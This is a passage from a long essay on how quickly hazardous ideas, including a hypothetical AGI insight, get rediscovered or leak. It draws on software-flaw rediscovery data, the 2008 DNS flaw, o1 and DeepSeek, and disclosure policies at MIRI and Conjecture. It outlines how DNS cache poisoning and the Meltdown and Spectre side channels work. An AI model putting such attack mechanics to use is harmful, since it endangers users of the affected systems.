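| Software | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser), 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser), 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
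| Android (phone system), 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library), 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These rates are probably too low, because few people report a flaw once a fix is available, and criminals don't report flaws at all. The records are also incomplete. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

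Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, found a much lower rate than Herr and colleagues did. They worked at RAND, an American research institute, and had access to over 200 secret flaws that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016, along with the programs it had written to exploit them. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of these flaws. Over 90 days, the figure was 0.87%. Herr and colleagues found that second parties had reported 9.5% of Chrome flaws and 20.2% of Android flaws within three months. On average, the secret flaws lasted 6.9 years before becoming publicly known. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

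Much of the gap comes from who was searching. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw to its maker, and many of those parties used similar tools. Ablon and Bogart compared one skilled private group with the public. They suggest that people who want to exploit flaws look for different ones than people who want to report them, and that automatic testing tends to find different flaws than careful reading of the code. They also had usable dates for only about 127 flaws, and outsiders can't check the data because it is still secret.

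Böck, a technology journalist, makes the more basic objection that Ablon and Bogart could not know how many of the group's flaws other people had found, because they could not see what every other secret collector held. If two spy agencies have the same flaw and neither uses it openly, it looks as though only one of them has it. The 5.76% is therefore better read as the rate at which secret flaws became public, and the true rate of rediscovery must be at least that high. Someone with an AGI insight who watches for publications likewise cannot tell how many others have found it and kept quiet.

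A secret with a constant 5.76% chance of coming out each year would have an even chance of lasting about twelve years. At Android's 21.9%, that falls to less than three years. These rates don't carry over directly to AGI, because anybody can examine a program for flaws, companies pay people to look for them, and a finder can quickly confirm that a flaw is real. The more useful lesson is that the rate depends heavily on whether searchers look in the same places. People who work from neuroscience, as Byrnes does, may be quite likely to find each other's ideas but rather unlikely to find those of an engineer who trains LLMs.

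### Guessing the DNS flaw

People searching for an idea also look in the same places when somebody tells them where to look, as happened in the summer of 2008. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), the security researcher Dan Kaminsky was looking for a faster way to stream video when he stumbled on a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as google.com into the numerical addresses computers use.

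When a server needs an address, it asks another server and stores the answer. An attacker can try to send a false answer before the real one arrives, but has to guess a number from 0 to 65,535 that the real answer carries (Kaminsky, 2008). Attackers rarely got a chance to guess, because servers stored answers for up to several days. Kaminsky realised that an attacker could make the server ask about an endless series of names that don't exist, such as 1.google.com and 2.google.com. Each new name allows more guesses, and one correct guess is enough to take over google.com itself. In tests this took as little as ten seconds.

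Kaminsky called Paul Vixie, whose organisation supported the most widely used DNS software, and explained the flaw in about twenty seconds. Vixie told him never to repeat it on an insecure phone. On March 31, engineers from companies including Microsoft and Cisco met in secret to plan a repair. Some had boarded their flights without knowing what the flaw was. They chose a fix that would hide the flaw, because attackers often study repairs to find what was wrong. The companies released the fix together on July 8. Kaminsky announced that a serious flaw existed, promised details in early August, and asked other researchers not to speculate in public for thirty days.

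Experts from competing companies had kept the DNS flaw secret for more than three months. Its details became public thirteen days after the announcement, and some people had probably worked them out privately before then. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *DNS May Be Patched but Danger Still Lurks* (2008), people were working out the first details within two days.

Some researchers suspected that Kaminsky was exaggerating to promote his talk. To persuade them, he gave several the details in confidence on July 9, according to a timeline by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators. One was Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security. He was convinced, but still disliked the request for silence. On July 19, Ptacek (2008) complained on a mailing list that Kaminsky wanted to gag researchers who found the problem independently.

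Two days later Thomas Dullien, a German researcher who writes as Halvar Flake, published a guess. In *DNS Speculation*, Flake (2008) approved of nearly everything Kaminsky had done but argued that a ban on speculation would not give anyone more time. Suppose a person with some background in security would need N days to work out the flaw. A clever criminal whose income depended on it might need only N/4. If everyone refrains from guessing in public, nobody finds out what N is. If N were four days, people who thought they had a month to install the fix would have had only one day.

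Flake had done almost no work on internet protocols. He had spent a few minutes every other evening with a beginner's text on DNS, and he wrote that his guess was almost certainly wrong. The guess, which described the stream of made-up names and the forged answers, was mostly right. Dark Reading reported that Kaminsky called it "close". The same day, Matasano published a post confirming that Flake had figured out the flaw, apparently from a draft it had ready. In *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, a post on another mailing list, natron (2008) judged Flake's guess incomplete and noted that Matasano had supplied the missing details. eWeek reported that Matasano withdrew its post and Ptacek apologised, but copies had already spread. Working attack code appeared on July 23, and a week later the press reported an attack on a server belonging to AT&T.

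Flake was right that an outsider could find the flaw quickly, but his argument implies that publishing a guess is harmless if criminals could make the same guess. Yet attack code appeared only after he and Matasano had published. Matasano's confirmation probably mattered as much as Flake's guess, since it let everyone know which of many theories to pursue. Someone with an AGI insight can confirm a guess unintentionally, for example by readily explaining why nine suggestions are wrong and then declining to discuss the tenth.

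Kaminsky's attempt to win over the sceptics is also relevant to the anonymous commenter who wanted to sound credible without being specific. People doubted Kaminsky because he gave no details, and when he gave them details in private, one of them became the source of the leak. Schneier, in *The DNS Vulnerability*, thought that too many people knew about the flaw for it to stay secret and was surprised it had stayed secret so long. He later added a note that somebody else had found the flaw before Kaminsky, though one of his readers had argued that the earlier work concerned a different attack.

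### The value of a hint

A simple example shows why an announcement can matter so much. Suppose a problem has a hundred equally plausible approaches, exactly one works, and a team needs a year to test each. The team will take 50.5 years on average to find the right one. A hint that rules out ninety of them cuts the average to 5.5 years. News that an approach has worked can matter even if it rules out none of them, because a team that doubts any will work may never begin. Missing information can also be a hint, as when Flyorov noticed the absence of American papers on fission.

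The sceptics' hints vary in strength. The made-up words "flobination" and "grinkling" reveal almost nothing. A remark by Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, reveals rather more. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he discussed why people learn so much more reliably from a few examples than AI systems do. He said he had many opinions about what a system would need, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely, and this is one of them". He added that there was probably a way to do it, and that people's ability to learn this way was evidence that it could be done. Listeners learned which problem he thinks matters and that he considers it solvable, but not how he would solve it. Byrnes has told his readers roughly as much about the brain.

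### What OpenAI gave away about o1

A larger test of withheld methods began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, the first widely available LLM trained to reason at length before answering. The anonymous commenter counted this advance as one of the four or five missing breakthroughs.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) left out the training data, the model's size, the details of the algorithm, and what exactly OpenAI had rewarded. OpenAI also hid the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working on a problem, and showed users a summary. Its reasons included user experience, the wish to monitor the unedited text for signs of manipulation, and "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that customers had to pay for text they couldn't see.

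But OpenAI also revealed a lot. It said it had trained o1's chain of thought with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It published graphs showing that results kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. On the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI described how o1 learned to notice its mistakes, break problems into steps and change its approach when stuck, and it published the full chain of thought for a few example problems. Competitors now knew what kind of method worked, roughly how well it worked, and that it was worth spending more on.

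Most of the ingredients were already public. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that LLMs answer better when prompted to write out intermediate steps. The same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a method in which a model writes out its reasoning for many problems and is then trained on the attempts that reach the right answer. In July 2024, Reuters reported that an OpenAI project called Strawberry resembled STaR.

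The Chinese company DeepSeek had published another ingredient in February 2024, in a paper called *DeepSeekMath*. In this method the model answers each question several times, and each answer gets a score relative to the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely. If one of four answers is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Aᵢ is then +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The method takes less compute because it doesn't need a second large network to estimate how well the model is doing.

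In January 2025 DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which described a working training method, along with a model that anybody could download. In the simplest experiment, the researchers took a model that had only learned to predict text, gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. The model's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek trained the finished model, R1, first on a few thousand worked examples to make its reasoning readable and then in further rounds, and it scored 79.8%. The same week, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described a similar method for its model Kimi k1.5, which scored 77.5%.

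Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on a program that searches through branching lines of reasoning, or on a second model that grades every step. DeepSeek and Moonshot needed neither, and DeepSeek reported that it had tried both without success. OpenAI's silence had therefore hidden valuable information about how simple the method could be, and other groups probably wasted some effort as a result.

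It is unclear whether this was a rediscovery or a response to hints. Mark Chen, a senior research leader at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on independently finding some of the core ideas behind o1. *DeepSeekMath* also shows that the company was working along these lines seven months before OpenAI's announcement. But DeepSeek and Moonshot had both read the announcement, so their success within the same week is weaker evidence for Merton's view than it looks. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of training on output from OpenAI's models. When *Nature* published a revised R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied deliberately copying OpenAI's reasoning but acknowledged that web pages in their training data contained answers from OpenAI's models.

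The hidden chains of thought would have been worth copying, as Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed in *s1* (2025). They trained an existing open model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on sixteen chips and produced a strong reasoning model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is accurate, a company that hides its method can still give competitors much of the benefit by selling access to the model.

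The recipe for OpenAI's o1 stayed unpublished for about four months after the announcement, though DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model after only ten weeks. An LLM sceptic who publishes nothing can expect an idea to stay secret for longer, because competitors have no graph showing that it works. That protection ends when somebody publicly demonstrates a system built on the idea. Keeping the method secret would then delay competitors by months, if o1 is a guide, and perhaps less if Byrnes is right that a gaming chip is enough to repeat the work.

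### People who change jobs

Companies lose ideas quickly despite their secrecy rules. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for "How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?" (1985). Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. The routes included employees who changed jobs, informal conversations between engineers, shared suppliers, and customers.

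AI companies recruit heavily from each other. Shengjia Zhao, who worked on ChatGPT and o1 at OpenAI, became chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory in July 2025. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI, and the next month it sued OpenAI, which denied wrongdoing. A court can order someone to return files, but a researcher who remembers that a certain approach failed, or that a simple one worked, takes that knowledge to the next job without copying anything. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

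Suppose fifty people at a company know an idea, a tenth of them leave for a competitor each year, and each has a 20% chance of passing it on there. Five people leave each year, so the idea reaches a competitor once a year on average. The numbers are invented, but the result is close to what Mansfield found. To keep the idea secret for an average of ten years, the company would have to limit it to five people who left and passed it on at the same rates.

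How much a person must know to pass an idea on depends on the idea. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that tried to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s, and reported in "The TEA Set" (1974) that none succeeded using only written instructions. They needed contact with somebody who had already built one. If the missing piece of AGI also consists of many small tricks that nobody writes down, it will spread mainly through experienced people, and overheard remarks will do little harm. Byrnes expects the missing piece to be more compact. The flaw Kaminsky found took twenty seconds to explain over the phone, and an insight that brief could get out over lunch between people who both believe they are being discreet.

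### AI systems as discoverers

In software security, some discoverers are already machines. Google runs a set of programs called ClusterFuzz that feed junk input to its browser until it crashes and then report the likely flaws. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered when both ClusterFuzz and an outsider found it, but not when ClusterFuzz found it twice, because both reports came from the same source. If AI systems can search for new ideas in AI research, they will also add discoverers, though fewer than the number of copies running.

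AI companies claim that their systems do a growing share of their research, and Anthropic puts the share that Claude "leads" at about a quarter. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. But people still direct the intern and set the research priorities, and "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

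These are the companies' own measurements, and they mostly cover tasks that a person chose. An assistant like this speeds up rediscovery because a researcher can test ten hunches in the time one used to take, but the hunches still come from people. The independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, in which the papers' authors rejected the agents' results, supports this. Those agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one of the two cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. If the agents struggle even when someone gives them a good question, they are unlikely to be finding many hidden insights on their own, though models have improved since July.

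It can also be hard to tell whether an AI system discovered something or learned it from a user. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the enzyme system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to "Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?" (The New York Times, September 2026). Whatever part those findings played, anyone who develops an unpublished idea with a commercial AI system has already put that idea on another company's computers.

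Byrnes expects LLMs to help with research without finding the missing idea themselves, but he adds in *Foom & Doom 1* that he may not care much if he is wrong. He wants to prepare for what happens after the new kind of AI arrives, whoever or whatever discovers it. He considers the period before then a lesser problem, and one that most safety researchers already work on. That is a reasonable way to choose a research topic, but it doesn't help someone who has the idea decide whether to keep quiet. If LLMs can find the idea, silence protects it only until a company uses enough of them to work on the problem.

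His other beliefs make automated rediscovery more plausible than he suggests. He thinks progress depends on small experiments with toy models, which are the easiest kind to automate, and a company with a large data centre could run an enormous number of them. The agents might still fail to recognise success. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but an early version of a new learning algorithm may do worse than existing methods on every standard test, and an agent that keeps only what scores well would discard it.

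Agents at different companies could also discover the same idea at nearly the same time. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies make largely the same mistakes, so they may well have similar good ideas too. If one company's agents can find the insight, another company's may find it a few weeks later.

Suppose that human researchers alone would rediscover an idea at a rate of 10% a year. The idea would then have an even chance of staying hidden for about seven years. If automated research doubled the rate every year, that period would fall to two and a half years. If Byrnes is right that LLMs can't take the crucial step, speeding up all the other steps would shorten the seven years much less.

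## Rules a single researcher can follow

A researcher can decide what to do with an idea but can't stop other people or their machines from arriving at it too. Under the principle of conformity, the researcher should be less ready to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow this principle: the people who could act can discuss the decision, each can correct their own estimate for the curse, or each can defer to a rule or a group. All three are harder to apply to a hazardous insight than to most decisions.

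### Talking it over

Sharing all the evidence is the best remedy for the unilateralist's curse when people can do it. People with an AGI insight usually can't, because they may not know of one another and asking around can give the idea away. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that sharing information is sometimes the act in dispute. They add that people often still disagree after hearing all the same arguments.

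Researchers can still have some of the discussion in public. In the product *p* × *m* × *h*, the harm of getting AGI a month sooner, *h*, is the same for every such idea, so people can argue about it openly. Judging *p*, the chance that the idea is right, or *m*, the months it would save, requires knowing something about the idea. If holders disagree mainly about *h*, as Byrnes and many AI researchers seem to, they could settle much of their disagreement without revealing their ideas.

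### Correcting one's own estimate

A researcher can apply the corrected threshold without consulting anyone, but it depends on how many others have the same idea, which the researcher can rarely tell. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that people can do the calculation in practice, because they seldom have a number for the value of a real decision.

A researcher can still use a rougher version, which is to ask whether posting the idea would seem right even if they learned that three capable people had considered posting it and decided not to. If it wouldn't, the case for posting depends on a guess about other people that the researcher can't check.

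### Letting a rule decide

Bostrom and colleagues call the third approach moral deference, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". People who have the idea can keep their own opinion of it, but they act according to a rule or a group's decision.

The simplest rule is to follow existing laws and customs where they restrain optimists who would act alone. In 2003, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous content and seek outside advice. The agreement had no legal force, but it may have helped. However, someone about to post on a forum has no editor to defer to. National laws can also shift the problem from researchers to governments, because if every researcher obeys their own government, the most permissive government decides for the world.

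Another version is a majority vote among the people able to act. A third is an imagined vote, in which a holder discloses only if they judge that a majority of those people would be in favour. Bostrom and colleagues also consider letting the tallest person able to act decide for everyone, a deliberately silly rule that they don't expect anybody to adopt. It would remove the curse, because one person's errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but it wouldn't correct that person's bad judgement.

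They plot how several of these rules perform for five people. The figures below are calculated from their assumptions. The last column averages over all possible true values, and 100% is what people would achieve if they knew the true value.

| Rule for five holders | A harmful disclosure happens (V* = −1) | A good disclosure happens (V* = +1) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trusts their own estimate | 58% | nearly 100% | 53% |
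| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% | 71% |
| Each uses the corrected threshold, about 1.13 | 8% | 95% | 83% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 88% |
| All five pool their evidence | 1% | 99% | 91% |

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that voting does rather well and that letting the tallest person decide comes close to the threshold. This seems a little generous, but five people who defer to a randomly chosen member of the group do much better than five who each follow their own judgement.

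Their plot leaves out the imagined vote, which is the version a lone holder could most easily use. It works only if the holder knows something about what other people think. Someone whose evidence points to a value of 0.6 should expect a true value of 0.3. They should also expect other people's evidence to centre on 0.3, so they will imagine a majority in favour. Anyone else with positive evidence will do the same, which leaves the group in the top row of the table. The imagined vote restrains people who realise that they are unusually optimistic. An LLM sceptic who has read years of argument about AI risk may well realise this, but someone who has never met a person worried about AGI probably won't.

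### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues limit the vote to people able to act, mainly because such people are fairly easy to identify. They point out that this can bias the result in favor of the project, because it excludes people who judged the project harmful and so stopped developing the skills for it.

AI research could easily produce this bias. Suppose a hundred researchers might have found an insight, and sixty of them think earlier AGI would be harmful while forty think it would be good. If half of the sixty leave for other work because of their worries, the remaining seventy favour disclosure by forty to thirty, even though most of the original hundred were against it.

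Including the thirty outsiders in the vote again creates a new difficulty, because they don't know the idea and telling them would spread it. For imagined votes, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the researcher who has the idea picture a world in which the outsiders already know it, and ask whether those people would want it released in the real world, where hardly anyone does. This at least keeps the researcher from counting the outsiders' ignorance as consent.

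The outcome of an imagined vote can depend on who votes. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked them would presumably have voted against it, but the American public might have voted in favour. AGI would affect everybody, which is a reason to imagine a very wide vote, though a researcher with an idea that could lead to AGI would then have to guess the opinions of people who have never considered the matter.

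Arguably, a group should also exclude from a vote anyone who won't accept the result. If four of five people agree to follow the vote and the fifth intends to publish regardless, it seems unfair to let the fifth influence the others. But fairness hardly matters if the insight is hazardous, because the fifth person will release it anyway.

### An example

Suppose a researcher working alone has thought of a way for AI systems to keep learning after their training ends, and has drafted a forum post about it. Based on their evidence, they estimate the value of posting at 0.8, mostly because other people could find the idea's flaws. After allowing for their own fallibility, they expect the true value to be 0.4, so on their own judgement they would post.

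The researcher might first consider how rare the idea is. Nonlinear, a group that helps start projects meant to benefit the distant future, compiled advice on information hazards from many writers. According to one piece of advice, an idea that took a non-expert a day is probably already obvious to experts. Florian Dorner commented that the experts might instead have agreed to keep quiet. This researcher needed two years, so the idea may be rare.

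Next they show the draft to one trusted reader, preferably someone who gets their opinions from different sources and doesn't work for a company building AGI. The reader's evidence points to −0.5. Averaging 0.8, −0.5 and the starting point of zero gives 0.1, which is barely positive.

Consulting a reader adds another person who could disclose the idea. If each person who has the idea has a 2% chance of disclosing it each year, telling a second person cuts the expected silence from 50 years to 25. If ten people already have the idea, telling an eleventh cuts it only from 5 years to about 4.5. Consulting a reader therefore shortens the silence most when the fewest people have the idea. The choice of reader also matters, as Kaminsky's experience with the DNS flaw shows.

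It also helps to agree beforehand how the reader's opinion will count. If nobody else has the idea and V* = −1, a researcher deciding alone would post 16% of the time, compared with 8% if the two average their evidence and 2.5% if the reader has a veto. At V* = +1, the corresponding figures are 84%, 92% and 71%. Averaging is better than deciding alone in both cases. A veto prevents more harm but also blocks more good posts, though a blocked post can still go up later.

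The researcher then imagines a vote. They expect the LLM sceptics they know to say no. AI researchers in general might say yes, but many of those who would object may have left the field. A split vote hardly justifies posting. The silence of others also counts. If just one other person has had the idea, judged it on equally good evidence and decided against posting, the expected value drops from 0.1 to about −0.15.

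A researcher can wait a year before posting the idea. If nine other people have it, there is about a 16% chance that one of them discloses it in that time. If none of them does, the researcher loses little by waiting, since they can still post it the next year, and posting is irreversible. They could publish part of the idea now, such as its criticism of existing methods without the proposed fix, but that may show readers where to look for the fix.

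But the researcher might be too optimistic each time they reopen the question. It is therefore sensible to write down in advance what would change the decision, and to leave the draft alone until the date arrives or one of those things happens.

### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then mainly doing technical research on AI safety, adopted one of the strictest rules of this kind. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research, under which most results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

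MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the gradual adjustment by which developers train neural networks, and could not tell whether its work would also make AI more capable. It thought its results might turn out to resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation, which makes the answer more trustworthy but never makes the computer faster, so anyone who invented it could safely publish it. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but researchers relied on it to discover the methods that can.

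A second reason was psychological. Researchers who worried about dangerous ideas had been stopping themselves from having them, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. Under the new policy, they could tell a colleague first and consider the danger later, before sharing anything outside MIRI. This allows some of the joint deliberation that is impossible when a researcher tells no one, but it also means that more people know the idea. MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, get useful criticism and raise money.

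Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. Secrecy may have contributed by keeping out critics who could have found a flaw sooner, but nobody outside MIRI can check. At that point, MIRI still kept most of its other research private by default. By the time of its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI's top priority had become public communication and policy.

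The policy also left outsiders with little to judge. In the comments under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader objected that withholding most of its work was a poor strategy for an organisation that wanted money from the public. A MIRI employee replied that fear of speeding up AI accounted for less of the missing information than the reader assumed. Speaking personally, the employee said the research push of 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. If so, MIRI had little worth leaking, and we can learn little from its record about how well such a policy holds when the secret is valuable.

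### Leahy's copy of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. It withheld the full trained model, citing the risk of malicious use, and released a much smaller one (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Connor Leahy, a student, set out to copy the full version with computing time from Google. He announced that he would release his copy on July 1, published a long explanation, and asked readers to change his mind.

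Leahy changed his mind about releasing the model after talking to Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI. An earlier hour with OpenAI staff hadn't persuaded him. He still thought that releasing this model would do little harm, but he had come to believe that somebody would eventually build a dangerous one, and that researchers needed a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then. This is close to moral deference, since he changed what he would do more than what he believed about GPT-2.

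Leahy gave up little by withholding his copy of GPT-2. In *Addendum*, he admitted that it was much weaker than he had thought. On one standard test, where lower scores are better, OpenAI's model scored 18.67 and his scored 43.79. In his earlier post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he had also given the address of his code and instructions for building the training data, so he withheld the trained model but not the knowledge of how to make one. That August, two master's students released their own replication. In *OpenGPT-2*, they argued that their release made little difference because so many others could do the same, and that such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November.

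Leahy's restraint therefore barely delayed the release of such a model. His procedure is more impressive than its effect, because he announced his intention, set a date several weeks away, and read every reply. But he could hold that discussion in public because everyone already knew what he was proposing to release. Someone with a hazardous insight can't publish a long description of it and ask for objections.

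### Conjecture's written policy

Leahy went on to lead Conjecture, an AI safety company. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) divides projects into three levels. Only people named on a written list may know about a secret project, only certain groups about a private one, and anyone about a public one. Leahy, the coordinator, has access to every secret project, and anyone who leaks on purpose loses their job.

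Conjecture justified the small circles with arithmetic. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.95^30, or about 21%. At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. The company also considered it hazardous to reveal even that it was interested in a particular published technique for training networks faster.

A private project can become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. This removes the curse but gives every member a veto, so the most pessimistic member decides. If disclosure would be good (V* = +1) and ten members judge it independently, all ten will approve it only 18% of the time. One commenter disliked decisions by consensus and expected the outside readers to take months over what should take days. Another noted that the more people know a secret, the harder it is to share more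 widely, because each of them has to agree.

Conjecture's policy is unusually frank about how hard it is to keep secrets. Many of the staff were young immigrants who socialised mostly with their colleagues, and stressed or lonely employees are more likely to disclose something. Conjecture suggested giving people some work they could discuss, and perhaps letting a trusted friend know a project's general outline. An independent LLM sceptic usually has neither other work to discuss nor a friend who knows the outline. A third commenter asked for a report after six months, but acknowledged that the company might struggle to write one without revealing confidential information.

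### Recording an idea without revealing it

Researchers are tempted to publish partly because they fear that somebody else will get the credit. Some seventeenth-century scientists partly solved this problem by publishing their discoveries as anagrams. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later he revealed that they spelled the Latin for "as the extension, so the force", his law of springs. If somebody else had announced the law in the meantime, he could have shown that he already knew it.

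A cryptographic hash does the same job better. It is a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone can compute the hash of a file in a moment, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash. To record an idea, a researcher would

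1. write it down in full, with their name;
2. add a long string of random characters;
3. compute the hash of the whole file and post it somewhere public that records the date;
4. keep the file, unchanged, until it is time to reveal it.

The researcher publishes c = H(r, m), where m is the document, r is the random string and H is the hash function. When they later release m and r, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c. The random string stops people from identifying a short document by guessing. Without it, if m were a sentence naming one of a million possible techniques, a computer could hash all million sentences within seconds and find the match. The researcher also has to keep the file unchanged, since moving one comma changes the hash completely.

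The anonymous commenter who stored dated predictions somewhere safe could use this method to let strangers check the date. But a matching hash proves little beyond the date. It doesn't show that the idea was good or that its owner understood why it mattered. It doesn't even show that the owner believed it, because somebody could post hashes of fifty conflicting ideas and later reveal only the one that came true. Readers would need some assurance that the owner had posted no other hashes.

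The researcher also has to reveal the file to claim credit, which discloses the idea if it is still secret. The hash therefore becomes useful only after somebody else has disclosed the idea. It could still make silence a little easier, because a researcher who would lose less by coming second has less reason to hurry.

Other scientists may give a researcher very little credit for an unpublished idea. Bostrom and colleagues remark that science awards honours for originality and precedence, but custom usually gives precedence to the first person to publish. The structural biologists who lost a race at least had finished work to show, whereas a researcher with only a cryptographic hash and a two-page note has not persuaded anyone. That researcher also has no respected readers to vouch for the work, as Breit's committee could for physicists in 1940.

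## Institutions that could hold silence together

Companies, computer-security teams, biologists and governments have found other ways to hold back valuable or dangerous knowledge since Breit's committee. How well each would work for a hazardous insight depends on which holders of the insight it covers, whether it lowers *c* (the personal gain from disclosing), and whether it can operate without telling many more people the idea.

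### Publication review inside companies

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes some of the details. "Strategic" papers on generative AI have to wait six months, and researchers often have to convince several staff members that a paper is worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, in 2017.

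*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes DeepMind's publication controls as a way to keep a competitive advantage. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind has blocked some papers entirely, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad. Blocking those comparisons does nothing to delay AGI, so safety can't explain that part of the policy. According to Berkowitz's blog, DeepMind replies that the rules tell researchers early on which work they will be able to publish, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

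Anthropic gave a safety motive in "Core Views on AI Safety" (March 2023), where it said that it generally doesn't publish research that makes AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce how much it published. In its technical report on GPT-4 (March 2023), it cited competition as well as safety when it withheld the model's size, data and training method. In these statements, which are several years old, neither company explains who decides what to withhold or on what grounds.

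A company's motive for hiding an idea affects how long the secrecy lasts. If the motive is commercial, the company can release the idea once rivals have caught up or the product is on sale, perhaps after six months. If the company hid the idea because it might bring AGI closer, the danger would be the same after six months. A safety motive should also make the company cautious about using the idea itself, so an outsider trying to identify the motive could ask whether the company has slowed its own work on the idea.

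Whatever the motive, review covers ideas that employees have at work, and it spreads them to few other people because the reviewers already work for the company. Employees have less to gain from publishing without permission, since they risk losing a well-paid job. But review can make leaving more attractive, and employees who leave for a competitor take their ideas with them. Berkowitz mentions current and former DeepMind staff who were frustrated by the change. Review doesn't cover independent researchers, and many of the people who run the small experiments that worry Byrnes have no employer who would object.

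### Embargoes with an end date

People who find a flaw in a computer system often report it privately to the maker and agree on a publication date that leaves time for a repair. Google's security team, Project Zero, normally allows 90 days. The DNS flaw of 2008 stayed secret for about that long before it was announced, and a larger embargo in 2017 lasted more than twice as long.

On June 1, 2017, Jann Horn of Project Zero told the chip designers Intel, AMD and ARM about flaws in their processors. A modern processor saves time by guessing which instructions it will need next and running them early. If the guess was wrong, or if the program wasn't allowed to read the data, the processor throws the result away. The discarded work still leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data, and a program can detect them by timing reads from different places in memory. One flaw, Meltdown,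 let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system, including passwords. A related flaw, Spectre, let an attacker trick another program into leaking its secrets.

Chip designers, operating-system developers and cloud companies all had to work on the repairs, so they agreed to stay silent until January 9, 2018. The Register, a technology news site, broke the story on January 2, and the companies published the details the next day. The silence lasted 215 of the planned 222 days, even though people at many competing companies knew about the flaws.

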